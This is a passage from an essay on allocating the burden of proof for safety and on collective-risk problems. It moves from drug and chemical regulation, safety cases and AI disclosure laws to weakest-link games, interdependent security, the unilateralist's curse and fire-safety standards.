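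These later checks often find safety problems. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a review of how animal research translates into treatments, cites a finding that about a third of the new drugs approved in the United States from 2001 to 2010 later needed a significant safety action, usually a prominent new warning. Withdrawals are much rarer. In Canada, companies or regulators withdrew 22 of the 528 drugs approved from 1990 to 2009, according to *How safe are new drugs?*. A drug that needs a new warning may still do more good than harm, so the warning doesn't mean that approval was a mistake. But it does show that even a strict test before sale supports only a provisional judgement.

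### Chemicals that went on sale first

The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a compromise that ended a five-year stalemate in Congress, let companies go on selling the roughly 62,000 industrial chemicals already on the market. To restrict one, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to prove that it posed an "unreasonable risk".

The EPA could order a company to test a chemical only after showing that the chemical might be dangerous, which was hard to do without test results. Companies had to notify the agency before making a new chemical, but did not have to test it. *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, found that in almost 30 years the EPA had required testing of fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals and had restricted only five. Only about 15% of the notices for new chemicals included any health or safety test data.

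Asbestos shows how heavy the burden of proof was. It causes cancer, and the EPA spent about ten years preparing a ban on most products that contained it. In 1991 a federal court overturned most of the ban, partly because the agency had not shown that milder measures would be inadequate. The court also noted that some likely substitutes could cause cancer.

The law also treated similar chemicals differently depending on when they reached the market. EPA's *New Chemicals and Existing Chemicals* acknowledged that the agency might restrict a new chemical while leaving an older one of equal or greater toxicity alone. It warned that people might wrongly assume the older chemical was safe because there were no rules for it.

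Yen and Bowers (2021) explain in *Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* that Congress reformed the act in 2016 partly because of long-standing concerns that the EPA lacked the power to obtain information and control dangerous chemicals. The agency must now reach a decision on each new chemical before a company may make it, and it can order tests more easily. It must also evaluate the older chemicals, but companies may sell these in the meantime. By the end of 2024 the EPA had issued final restrictions on five of the first ten it evaluated, including the only type of asbestos that companies still imported. In December 2023 it began choosing five more to evaluate. At that pace, it would need many centuries to evaluate all the older chemicals.

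The European Union chose the opposite rule for old and new chemicals alike. Under its REACH regulation, which took effect in 2007 and follows the principle "no data, no market", a company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it and supply safety data. Larger quantities require more data. By the final deadline for existing chemicals in 2018, companies had registered 21,551 substances, according to the European Chemicals Agency. By 2022 the EU had listed 59 especially dangerous substances that companies may use only with specific permission.

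Comparing 21,551 registrations with fewer than 200 American test orders exaggerates the difference, because a company can register a chemical without testing it, for example by arguing that it resembles one somebody has already tested. The agency originally had to check only 5% of the registrations for compliance, and the EU raised this minimum to 20% in 2020. Counts of registrations and orders are also a poor measure of how much illness either law prevented, but they do show that companies produced far more information when they needed it to stay in business.

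### The precautionary principle

People who want to regulate before there is proof of harm often appeal to the precautionary principle, which comes in weak and strong forms. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, contains the weak form. It says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. The strong form also moves the burden of proof. In the Wingspread Statement of 1998, a group of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists declared that the proponent of a potentially harmful activity should have to show that it is safe.

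*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) accepts the weak form but argues that the strong form gives no guidance, because it forbids every option, including doing nothing. A government that bans nuclear power because of possible accidents may end up burning more coal, which also kills people. Strict drug testing protects patients from bad drugs but delays good ones. In 2001 the US government was considering a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water, which would cost more than $200 million a year and save between 5 and 112 lives. But the higher costs might also close some local water systems and drive people to private wells containing even more arsenic. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some of these risks and overlook others.

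Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that Sunstein attacks a caricature of the principle, one that demands regulation of any possible risk, even on speculative evidence and at high cost. The Wingspread Statement says who must provide the evidence but leaves lawmakers to decide how much is enough. They could ask a company to show that a product's benefits outweigh its risks. Sachs adds that American law already works this way for drugs, pesticides and nuclear plants, and that the drug industry has remained highly innovative.

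Other defenders of the precautionary principle, discussed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reply that the risks of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. The philosopher Daniel Steel proposes that a precaution should pass the same test as the activity it restricts. For example, the principle could not recommend replacing nuclear power with coal if doing so would itself cause serious harm.

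Sunstein's objection defeats a ban on everything that might be harmful, but Sachs does not defend such a ban. Drug approval supports both of them, since it hasn't caused paralysis but does delay some good medicines. Once lawmakers count the harm done by delay, they still have to decide how much evidence to require, and the precautionary principle alone can't settle that.

Sunstein also regards the weak form as a truism. It still seems worth stating, because companies and governments have often used the lack of conclusive proof as a reason not to act, as they did for years with asbestos.

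The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has tried to define when strong precaution makes sense. Under a rule called maximin, people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This can be absurdly cautious. If one option yields either 7 or 6 units of benefit and another yields 15 or 5, maximin favors the first, giving up a chance at 15 to avoid the risk of getting 5 instead of 6. Gardiner would therefore use maximin only if nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably, the other options could turn out unacceptably badly, and those bad outcomes are realistic. People must also care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees. Buying insurance fits these conditions fairly well, because most people would pay a small sum to avoid losing their home.

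The philosopher Max More proposed the proactionary principle as an alternative to the precautionary principle. It treats the freedom to innovate as highly valuable and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict a technology. Under this principle, regulators should assess risks scientifically, respond in proportion to them, and count the benefits that a restriction would prevent. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Reject the Precautionary Principle, a Threat to Technological Progress* makes the related argument that new technologies often protect people from the dangers of older ones.

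More is right that delay has victims, but the 1976 chemicals law shows what can happen when regulators have to prove harm and companies have little reason to look for it. Waiting for proof can also make a danger harder to control. Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* discusses David Collingridge's dilemma: people at first know too little about a technology to regulate it well, and by the time they know enough, businesses and users depend on it and resist change. Parson thinks the dilemma is real but that societies have often overcome it, especially when a new technology causes harm in a familiar way, such as releasing a known pollutant.

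### Safety cases and the Nimrod

Requiring a technology's maker to show that it is safe achieves little if nobody examines the evidence properly. Sachs acknowledges that a poorly funded review can give only the appearance of scrutiny, and cites the lax oversight before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010.

In some British industries, the owner has to present the evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Nuclear regulators developed this approach after a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957. It spread to the offshore oil industry after explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, recommended that each operator show how it would control the dangers on its own platform, because following general rules was not enough. Regulations made this compulsory in 1992.

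A safety case begins with a main claim, such as that the risk from fire on a platform is as low as reasonably practicable. The operator then divides this into smaller claims: that gas leaks are rare, that valves will cut off the gas if there is a leak, and that workers can shelter in a refuge until help arrives. Each claim needs evidence, such as records of past leaks, tests of the valves, and calculations of how long the refuge would keep out smoke. The operator must also explain why the smaller claims together support the main one. A reviewer can then challenge a particular step, for instance by asking whether an explosion that starts a fire would also break the valves.

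On 2 September 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a team at the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) investigated how the danger had gone unnoticed. As Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* recounts, the safety case had taken four years to produce, and Haddon-Cave's review described it as "virtually worthless as a safety tool". According to Haddon-Cave, careful work would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the accident.

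The people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the task as paperwork. But engineers had modified the aircraft during that time, for example by adding equipment for refuelling in the air, and some of these changes brought new risks. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* adds that the safety case gave a false sense of security and took resources away from managing safety. It also quotes Lord Cullen, who said after a rail crash that safety cases were meant to be "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves".

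A maker who has to argue that a product is safe will naturally look for evidence that it is. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases". The government accepted 80 of his review's 84 recommendations but rejected this one, according to the Military Aviation Authority (2014). A new name would probably have changed little. Paying a separate team to look for flaws in the argument would help more, although QinetiQ's role shows that appointing an independent adviser is not enough.

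### Where AI laws put the burden

AI laws in December 2026 mostly require developers to disclose their safety practices, and do not require approval before a model is released. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements but allows 72 hours for reporting an incident, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

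Illinois goes further in checking what companies say. Its SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The Nimrod's safety case is a warning about such audits, since an auditor may confirm that a company followed its own plan without checking whether the plan would work.

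The European Union's AI Act puts more of the burden on developers. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, though the developer may present evidence to rebut the presumption. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. But developers don't need the Commission's permission to release a model, so officials must act to stop a release. The Act requires makers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to show that the systems meet its standards before selling them. The EU has postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

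| Products | Who must supply evidence | If the evidence is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US drugs since 1962 | The maker | The drug stays off the market |
| Older US chemicals, 1976 to 2016 | The regulator | Sales continue |
| EU chemicals under REACH | The maker or importer | Sales must stop |
| Advanced AI models in California | The developer, who publishes its own plan | The developer may be fined but can release the model |

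Disclosure can still improve safety, because outsiders can criticise a published plan and a company may face penalties for breaking it. It also costs less and causes less delay than a licence. But if a developer reports that it does not know whether a model is dangerous, none of the three state laws automatically stops the release.

### A ban until scientists agree

Some campaigners want a much stricter rule for superintelligence, AI that is far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing such AI until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Like drug law, this puts the burden of proof on developers and withholds permission when evidence is lacking, but the statement does not specify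 which tests would count or who would judge the results, as drug law does.

Critics object that no evidence could meet such a condition. Nobody can test a system that does not exist, and tests of weaker systems may be poor evidence about stronger ones. A ban presented as temporary would then be permanent.

The objection is right if consensus means agreement that a disaster is impossible, because no technology would meet that standard. But scientists can also agree that a technology is safe enough to use, as most do about approved vaccines, even though a few people have serious reactions. The harder problem is that their agreement depends on experience with vaccines, and a ban would prevent similar experience with superintelligence.

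Drug law deals with this problem by letting companies test an unapproved drug in stages, first on animals and then on small groups of volunteers. A similar rule for AI could allow slightly more capable systems once developers had shown they could control the existing ones. Such a rule would work only if people could recover from a failure at any stage. Many supporters of a ban doubt that humanity could recover from losing control of a superintelligence.

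Those supporters could instead defend the ban on Gardiner's grounds, without claiming that developers could ever meet the condition for lifting it. They would have to show that a catastrophe is a realistic possibility and that people would give up relatively little by waiting. Someone with an incurable disease that advanced AI might help cure could reasonably dispute the second point. Supporters who want a temporary ban could answer much of the objection by stating how much risk they would accept and what evidence would persuade them that developers had reached that level.

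## Why one actor's care is not enough

A licence or safety case usually covers one developer's technology. If many developers could each cause the same disaster, the public could face a combined risk it would not have accepted from a single developer, even if every developer met the required standard.

### How small risks add up

Suppose each of n actors independently has a chance p of causing a shared disaster in a given year. The chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of a disaster is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, five actors create a risk of about 5% a year, and fifty create about 39%. Risk also builds up over time, so the five actors have about a 63% chance of causing a disaster within 20 years.

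If one of the fifty actors eliminated its risk, the total would fall only from 39.5% to 38.9%. For the total to fall to 1%, each would have to reduce its risk to about 1 in 5,000 a year. Even if 49 got down to 1 in 10,000, a single careless actor with a 10% risk would keep the total above 10%.

Like the calculations for backup generators, the formula assumes that failures are independent. A shared weakness makes losing all the backup power more likely, because that takes many failures at once, but it makes a shared disaster less likely if each actor's own risk stays the same, because one failure is enough and the failures fall in fewer years. If the fifty actors always failed in the same years, the total risk would be 1% a year, and if no two ever failed in the same year, it would be 50%.

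The number of actors may also grow. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) argues that a deeper understanding of nature gives individuals and small groups more power to do harm as well as good. In 1960 only the great powers could plausibly threaten humanity's existence, and doing so took a sizeable share of the world's resources. By 2026, in Nielsen's view, bioengineering had plausibly put world-changing destruction within reach of much smaller groups. This is a judgement about a trend, and nobody has counted the actors or measured p for them.

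### Three ways that efforts combine

Whether one actor's extra care helps depends on how different actors' efforts combine. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) compares three ways they can combine.

Sometimes the efforts add up. The smog over a city depends on the total exhaust from all its cars, so each cleaner car helps a little. In other cases only the smallest effort counts, which is called the weakest-link rule. Hirshleifer imagined a flat island called Anarchia, where each citizen builds a dike along their own stretch of coast. If the sea gets over the lowest dike, it floods the whole island. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest effort counts. When several laboratories look for a vaccine against a new disease, one good vaccine may be enough for everybody.

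In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian worked out who would make the effort in each case if every actor considered only its own costs and benefits. When efforts add up, the actor with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does everything, and the others free-ride. That actor stops when more effort is no longer worthwhile for itself, although it might still be worthwhile for the group. Suppose one more step towards clean air costs 100 and is worth 30 to each of ten towns. The step is worth 300 in total, but no town will pay for it alone. If there were more identical towns, the step would be worth more in total, but each town would still be no more willing to pay for it.

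Varian's result that one actor does all the work depends on his assumption that each unit of effort costs the same. If each additional unit costs an actor more than the last, several actors may contribute, but they will still do too little. Under the best-shot rule, one actor also does all the work in Varian's model, and Hirshleifer found that this rule makes the shortfall worse.

Free-riding is harder under the weakest-link rule, because a citizen of Anarchia who builds a low dike gets flooded too. Hirshleifer thought this helped explain why people are often unselfish in disasters, when everyone's survival may depend on each person doing their duty. But nobody gains by building higher than the lowest dike, so the citizen with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level for the whole island. In a larger group, the least willing member is likely to be even less willing. Varian found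 that when actors differ, adding more of them makes a system less reliable under the weakest-link rule, but more reliable if efforts add up.

The fifty actors with a 1% risk each are close to the case where efforts add up, because small risks roughly add. The group with one careless member is closer to the weakest-link case, since further care by the other 49 would make almost no difference.

Even identical citizens on Anarchia face another difficulty. Each has a reason to build a dike two metres high if they expect the others to do so, but no reason to start if they expect the others to build none.

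### When a neighbour's risk undermines your precautions

The same problem can arise when protection is a yes-or-no choice. In 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Scotland. According to *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002), the bomb was in a bag that somebody had checked in with another airline, which transferred it to Pan Am. An airline that screens every bag it checks in can therefore still lose an aircraft to a bag that another airline failed to screen.

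Kunreuther and Heal's model has two identical airlines. A bomb costs an airline 1,000. Each airline has a 10% chance of a loss from its own bags unless it screens them, and a 20% chance of a loss from the other airline's bags unless the other airline screens them. Suppose screening costs 90, slightly less than in their example. The table shows one airline's total expected cost.

| | The neighbour screens | The neighbour does not screen |
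| --- | --- | --- |
| The airline screens | 90 | 290 |
| The airline does not screen | 100 | 280 |

If neither airline screens, each expects to lose 100 from its own bags and another 180 from its neighbour's. The second figure is 180 rather than 200 because a second bomb does no further damage in the model, so the neighbour's bags matter only in the 90% of cases where the airline's own bags cause no loss.

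Screening saves an airline 10 if its neighbour also screens, but leaves it 10 worse off if its neighbour doesn't. Two outcomes are therefore stable: both airlines screen, or neither does. In each case, neither airline gains by changing its choice alone, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. Two sensible airlines could remain unprotected indefinitely, each expecting to lose 280, when each could be safe for 90.

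Screening is worth 100 to an airline if its neighbour also screens, but only 80 if its neighbour does not, because a fifth of the aircraft it would have saved are still lost to unscreened bags from the neighbour. If screening costs less than 80, each airline will screen whatever the other does. If it costs between 80 and 100, the airlines can settle into both screening or neither screening, since in either case an airline would lose by switching alone.

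The problem changes when screening costs more than 100. If it costs 150, both airlines would still be better off if both screened, since each would pay 150 instead of 280. But each does better by not screening, whatever its neighbour does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. At a cost of 90, an airline will screen if it is confident that its neighbour will, but at 150 it would break any agreement to screen that nobody enforced.

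The range of costs at which both outcomes are stable depends on how dangerous the neighbour is. Kunreuther and Heal describe the 20% as the chance that an airline passes on a dangerous bag once it has accepted one, but their calculation uses it as the chance that the neighbour causes a loss. If the neighbour accepted a bomb 10% of the time and passed on a fifth of those, it would cause a loss only 2% of the time, and both outcomes would be stable only if screening cost between 98 and 100. With two actors, the trap is therefore serious only if each poses a large danger to the other.

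The problem can become much worse with many actors. Suppose ten computers share a network, with the same numbers as before, and an infection in any one of them can spread to all the rest. If the other nine owners have no protection, the chance that at least one of them passes on an infection is 1 − 0.8^9, or about 87%. Protecting your own computer is then worth only about 13, compared with 100 if all the others were protected. As the network grows, the value of protecting one computer alone falls towards zero. By contrast, screening in the model is always worth at least 80 to an airline, however many airlines there are, because each transferred bag can reach only one of them.

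Flats in a large building are in between, since a fire usually spreads to nearby flats but not to the whole building. Kearns and Ortiz (2003), in *Algorithms for Interdependent Security Games*, point out that sprinklers usually put out only small fires at an early stage. Sprinklers may therefore do little against a fire that began in another flat, so an owner whose neighbours have none may reasonably decide not to buy them.

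### Tipping a group into safety

Changing a few actors' choices can be enough to change everyone's. On the network of ten computers, protection is worth 100 × 0.8^k to an owner when k of the others are unprotected. If it costs 50, an owner will buy it when three others are unprotected, because it is then worth 51, but not when four are, because it is then worth only 41. So if six owners protect their computers, the remaining four will too, since each has three unprotected neighbours, but if only five do, nobody else will join them.

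Heal and Kunreuther (2004), in *Interdependent Security*, call the smallest group that can start this process the minimum critical coalition, and show that it is the cheapest. A government could pay six of the ten owners to protect their computers, and the other four would follow. It could then stop paying, because once all ten have protection, each owner has a reason to keep it.

Tipping works less well when the actors differ. If screening costs one airline more than 100 and the other less than 80, the second will screen and the first will not, whatever each expects the other to do.

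Individual care also fails when other people's precautions make your own less useful. If everyone around you has had a flu vaccine, you are unlikely to catch flu and have less reason to get vaccinated. Kunreuther and Heal therefore expect vaccination to settle at a level where only some people are vaccinated. A visible burglar alarm has a different effect, since it may send the burglar next door. A hidden tracking device in a car protects other owners as well, because thieves cannot tell which cars have one. Kunreuther and Heal cite a study of one such device, LoJack, which found that buyers received less than 10% of its total benefit to society.

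### What insurance, liability and rules change

Insurance gives people a reason to take precautions if the insurer charges careful customers less. But an insurer normally pays for its own customer's losses, whoever caused them, so it will reward an airline for making its own aircraft safer but not for making other airlines' aircraft safer.

A single insurer covering both airlines would have a reason to reward an airline for reducing both its own losses and its neighbour's. When neither airline screens, the insurer expects to pay out 560. If one starts screening, the expected payout falls to 300, with 200 for that airline and 100 for its neighbour. The insurer saves 260, so it could easily offer a discount large enough to cover the cost of screening. This is an advantage of a monopoly or a public insurance scheme, though a monopoly might keep most of the savings.

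Courts could instead make an airline pay for damage that its bags do to others. But after an explosion it is hard to prove which airline the bag came from, and Kunreuther and Heal knew of no case in which a court had held anyone liable for harming others by failing to invest in protection.

The form of liability also matters. Under strict liability, whoever causes a loss pays for it, however careful they were. Varian shows that this can work when efforts add up, if liability falls on the actor who can reduce the risk most cheaply. It fails under the weakest-link rule, because a citizen who expects full compensation for a flood has no reason to maintain a dike, and the island needs everyone's dike. A negligence rule works better here, with the court setting a standard of care and only those who fall below it having to pay. The citizens also learn from this standard how high a dike to expect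 from one another, but the court has to know the right height.

A tax on airlines that do not screen requires less evidence about each accident. If screening costs 90, any tax above 10 would make screening worthwhile for an airline even if its neighbour did not screen. If the tax worked, no airline would pay it. A subsidy of the same size would have the same effect on the airlines, but the government would have to pay for it. If screening costs 150, the tax would have to exceed 70 and stay in place permanently.

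A legal requirement is simpler. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress required airlines to screen all checked bags for bombs. Kunreuther and Heal thought the airlines could have done this themselves through their trade association, IATA, by agreeing to screen every bag and to refuse transfers from any airline that did not. The threat of losing transfer passengers would have given each airline a reason to comply.

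### Experiments with the weakest link

These models identify the stable outcomes, but they don't show which one people will reach. Economists have tested this with a game. Each player chooses a whole number from 1 to 7 without talking to the others, and is paid based on their own number and the group's lowest number. In one version, the players earn 90 cents each if they all choose 7, and 30 cents each if they all choose 1. A player who chooses 7 when somebody else chooses 1 loses 30 cents. As on Anarchia, any number is stable if everyone chooses it.

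Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* collects results from several earlier experiments. The table shows how groups were doing by the fifth round.

| Players in each group | Number of groups | Groups where everyone chose 7 | Groups where somebody chose 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
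| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

There were few large groups, but the pattern is very clear. Part of the reason is that the larger the group, the less likely it is that everyone will choose 7. If each player has a 90% chance of choosing 7, a pair will both do so 81% of the time, while a group of 15 will all do so only 21% of the time. Players who realise this choose lower numbers to protect themselves, which makes a high number even riskier for the rest. No player could gain by cheating, so the groups failed only because their members could not rely on one another.

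Weber then tested groups that started small. Five groups that began with 12 players all fell to a lowest choice of 1. Nine other groups began as pairs and slowly grew to 12, and newcomers could see all the earlier results. When these groups first reached 12 players, three still had everyone choosing 7, three had a lowest choice between 3 and 5, and three had fallen to 1. In three more groups, newcomers could not see the earlier results, and all three had fallen to 1 by the time they had eight players. Growing slowly therefore helped only when newcomers could see the earlier results, and even then it often failed.

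Letting players choose their partners worked much better. *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games* (Riedl, Rohde and Strobel, 2011) tested this in groups of 8 and 24 players. In some groups, two players affected each other's pay only if both agreed to interact, and players with more partners could earn more. In early rounds, players who chose high numbers refused to interact with those who chose low ones. The excluded players soon raised their numbers to be accepted again. Even the groups of 24 quickly reached the best outcome, with everyone choosing 7 and interacting with everyone else. Groups that couldn't choose partners drifted down to low numbers.

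Airlines can refuse one another's unscreened bags, and network managers can disconnect an infected computer. But exclusion works only when the danger can be kept out, and no country can cut its neighbours off from the air they share. A country could still threaten to withhold something else its neighbours want, such as trade.

Seeing what others are doing can also help. Deck and Nikiforakis (2011), in *Perfect and imperfect real-time monitoring in a minimum-effort game*, let players watch one another's choices as they made them. Almost all groups reached the best outcome when everyone could see everyone else. When players sat in a circle and could see only their immediate neighbours, they did no better than players who could see no one. This suggests that arrangements in which each actor inspects only its closest partners may not help much.

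Promises work better when they are binding. In *A Road to Efficiency through Communication and Commitment*, Avoyan and Ramos (2023) found that groups playing a game did significantly better when players gradually committed themselves to what they said beforehand than when they only talked.

Players in such games risk small sums and usually have identical payoffs, whereas companies and governments have more to lose and often want different things. Companies and governments can also sign contracts and punish those who break them, which players in the basic game cannot. The experiments are therefore better evidence about which remedies are worth trying than about how often real groups fail.

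### When the most optimistic actor decides

Even a group of careful and unselfish people can do harm if any one of them can act alone. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner who thought a few would do little harm, imported some for hunting, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They suppose that several actors each estimate a project's value to the world and go ahead if the estimate is positive. The estimates contain random errors but are right on average. If any one actor can launch the project, it goes ahead whenever the highest estimate is positive, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the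 bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

Suppose that the project is harmful, with a true value of −1, and that the errors in the actors' estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each actor then has a chance p of about 16% of mistaking the project for a good one. The chance that at least one of N actors does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N, as with accidents. It is about 50% for four actors, 58% for five and 97% for twenty. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of twenty countries that could each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the atmosphere. The planet would cool even if only one of them decided to spray.

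The problem reverses when a project needs everyone's consent. If every signatory must ratify a treaty before it takes effect, the most pessimistic signatory decides the outcome, and good treaties will fail too often.

The most obvious remedy is for the actors to share and discuss their evidence. But they may still disagree, and sometimes sharing the evidence is itself dangerous, as when scientists are deciding whether to publish instructions for making a virus.

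Actors can also correct for the curse without talking to each other. Someone inclined to go ahead can ask why nobody else has, and act only if the project looks good by a wide margin. In one version of the model, their estimate of the project's value should be at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero with two actors, and a full standard deviation with four. This requires a rough idea of how many others could act, and more careful statistical reasoning than most people manage.

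A simpler solution is to follow a rule about who decides. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would lift the curse, because the choice would no longer depend on who was most optimistic. For the five actors, that rule would reduce the chance of the harmful project going ahead from 58% to 16%, and a majority vote would reduce it to about 3%. A vote would also block a project as beneficial as this one is harmful about 3% of the time, while five actors free to act alone would almost always carry it out. If a vote is impossible, each actor can try to imagine how it would turn out.

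In 1974, biologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms. The pause lasted until February 1975, when participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on guidelines for doing the work safely.

A vote among those able to act may still be biased. People who thought a technology was a bad idea may never have learned to build it, so the voters are likely to be unusually optimistic. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They also acknowledge that millions of people who could not carry out a project may have to live with its effects, and they leave open who should have a vote.

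The main objection to their proposal is that deferring to the group can suppress people who are right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to it presumably thought nobody should leak it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds the example of Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who made colleagues wash their hands, and argues that people already face strong pressure to conform. It recommends arguing against risky projects by citing specific harms instead of a general rule of deference.

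Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the dissenters who were right better than those who were wrong. They also accept that acting alone may have done more good than harm in the past, when people were far too deferential. Their model fits Ellsberg's case poorly because it assumes everyone is trying to serve the common good, and officials who hide their own failures may not be. Their advice to "comply in action, defy in thought" would protect open disagreement, but it would not have got the Pentagon Papers published.

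The case for deference is strongest when an action affects everyone and nobody can reverse it. Semmelweis could try handwashing on one ward and stop if more patients died, but nobody could undo the release of the rabbits. The LessWrong post also cites Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. Petrov's dissent helped to prevent an irreversible act, so it supports giving each person a veto over such acts, but not the power to start one alone. A veto makes wrongful inaction more likely, so it is worthwhile only if wrongful action would be much worse.

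### Safety that markets supply and safety they neglect

Companies often make their products safer without any agreement or vote, because unsafe products lose money. Nielsen calls this market-supplied safety and argues that it works well when an accident harms customers immediately and its cause is easy to trace. If a toaster gives people electric shocks, they know at once what hurt them and can buy another brand.

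Delay weakens this pressure. Asbestos and cigarettes cause illness decades after people breathe in the fibres or smoke, when the companies have already made their profits. Delay also hides the cause, since a smoker who develops heart disease might have developed it anyway. A company may therefore gain little by selling a safer product, because customers cannot see that it is safer.

Even immediate and obvious harm may do little to change a company's behaviour if it falls on someone else. A factory that dumps waste into a river harms people downstream, who may never have bought anything from it. They can't punish the factory by taking their business elsewhere, and its customers, who could, benefit from lower prices.

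Aviation is Nielsen's main example of a market that works. Nielsen once asked the deputy head of safety at a major airline what single change they would make if they could change anything. They said they would turn the passenger seats to face backwards, which would be very slightly safer but which passengers hate. Nielsen takes the fact that they could think of only such a small improvement to show how strong the demand for safety already is.

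Market pressure explains only part of aviation's safety, however. Passengers cannot inspect an engine, and they learn the cause of a crash because a treaty requires governments to investigate it. Regulators also ground dangerous aircraft before customers have time to react. Public institutions therefore do much of the work of making the consequences of a crash visible to airlines and passengers.

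Governments can sometimes help the market supply safety. Publishing test results makes hidden dangers easier to see, and requiring companies to set aside money for future claims makes them bear delayed costs sooner. A tax on pollution makes the polluter pay for harm to other people. None of these measures works well if the harm is too large for any company to pay for, or if nobody can tell who caused it. In those cases, governments usually have to require the precaution itself, as they do with fire codes.

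## How societies have dealt with fire, ozone loss and reactor accidents

Nielsen points out that people deal with fire by making the surroundings safer rather than by trying to make matches safe. Fire codes are part of this, along with slow-burning materials, alarms, sprinklers and fire crews. These measures depend on builders, manufacturers, landlords, insurers and neighbouring towns, most of whom will never have a serious fire themselves. Countries had to cooperate in a similar way to protect the ozone layer, as did the companies that run nuclear reactors to prevent accidents. The three cases are easier to compare if we ask who had to act, who could see whether they did, what happened to those who didn't, and how far the harm spread.

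### Hoses that did not fit

On 7 February 1904 a fire broke out in the basement of a building in Baltimore's business district. Engine crews from Washington arrived by train within a few hours, but their hoses did not fit Baltimore's hydrants. More crews came from New York, Philadelphia and other cities, but only some had hoses that fitted (Seck and Evans, 2004, *Major U.S. Cities Using National Standard Fire Hydrants*). The fire burned for 30 hours and destroyed 1,526 buildings.

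Early manufacturers patented their own screw threads, partly to keep out competitors, and by 1904 American towns used about 600 kinds of hose coupling. Fire chiefs had seen the danger long before. Cleveland's fire chief proposed work on a universal coupling at a convention in Baltimore in 1873, according to an early study of hose threads from NIST, the US standards agency.

The year after the fire, a committee of the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) set a standard size and thread for connecting hoses to hydrants. By 1914 only 287 of about 8,000 towns had hydrants and hoses that met it. Some cities changed only after a major fire of their own. In 1991 some of the crews who came to fight a fire in the hills of Oakland, California, could not connect their standard hoses to the city's larger outlets. The fire killed 25 people, and Oakland then replaced its hydrants. When Seck and Evans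 checked the 48 largest American cities in 2004, only 18 fully met the standard, although about 40 had at least the standard outlet for small hoses.

A town had to pay for new hydrants immediately, but would benefit only if it had a fire too big for its own crews and its neighbours used the same thread. This was not ordinary free-riding, because no town was safer for keeping nonstandard hydrants. Fire departments now commonly carry adaptors instead. An adaptor is less convenient than a common standard, but a department can buy one without waiting for others to agree.

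### Who makes buildings safer

Insurers were among the first to press for safer buildings. In 1835 Zachariah Allen, a Rhode Island mill owner, asked for a lower premium because his mill had unusually good fire protection. The insurer refused, so Allen persuaded other mill owners to insure one another. Because every member helped pay for every fire, they all had a reason to inspect each other's mills and turn away careless owners. Insurers later paid for laboratories that test products for fire hazards, and in 1905 their national association published a model building code that cities could copy.

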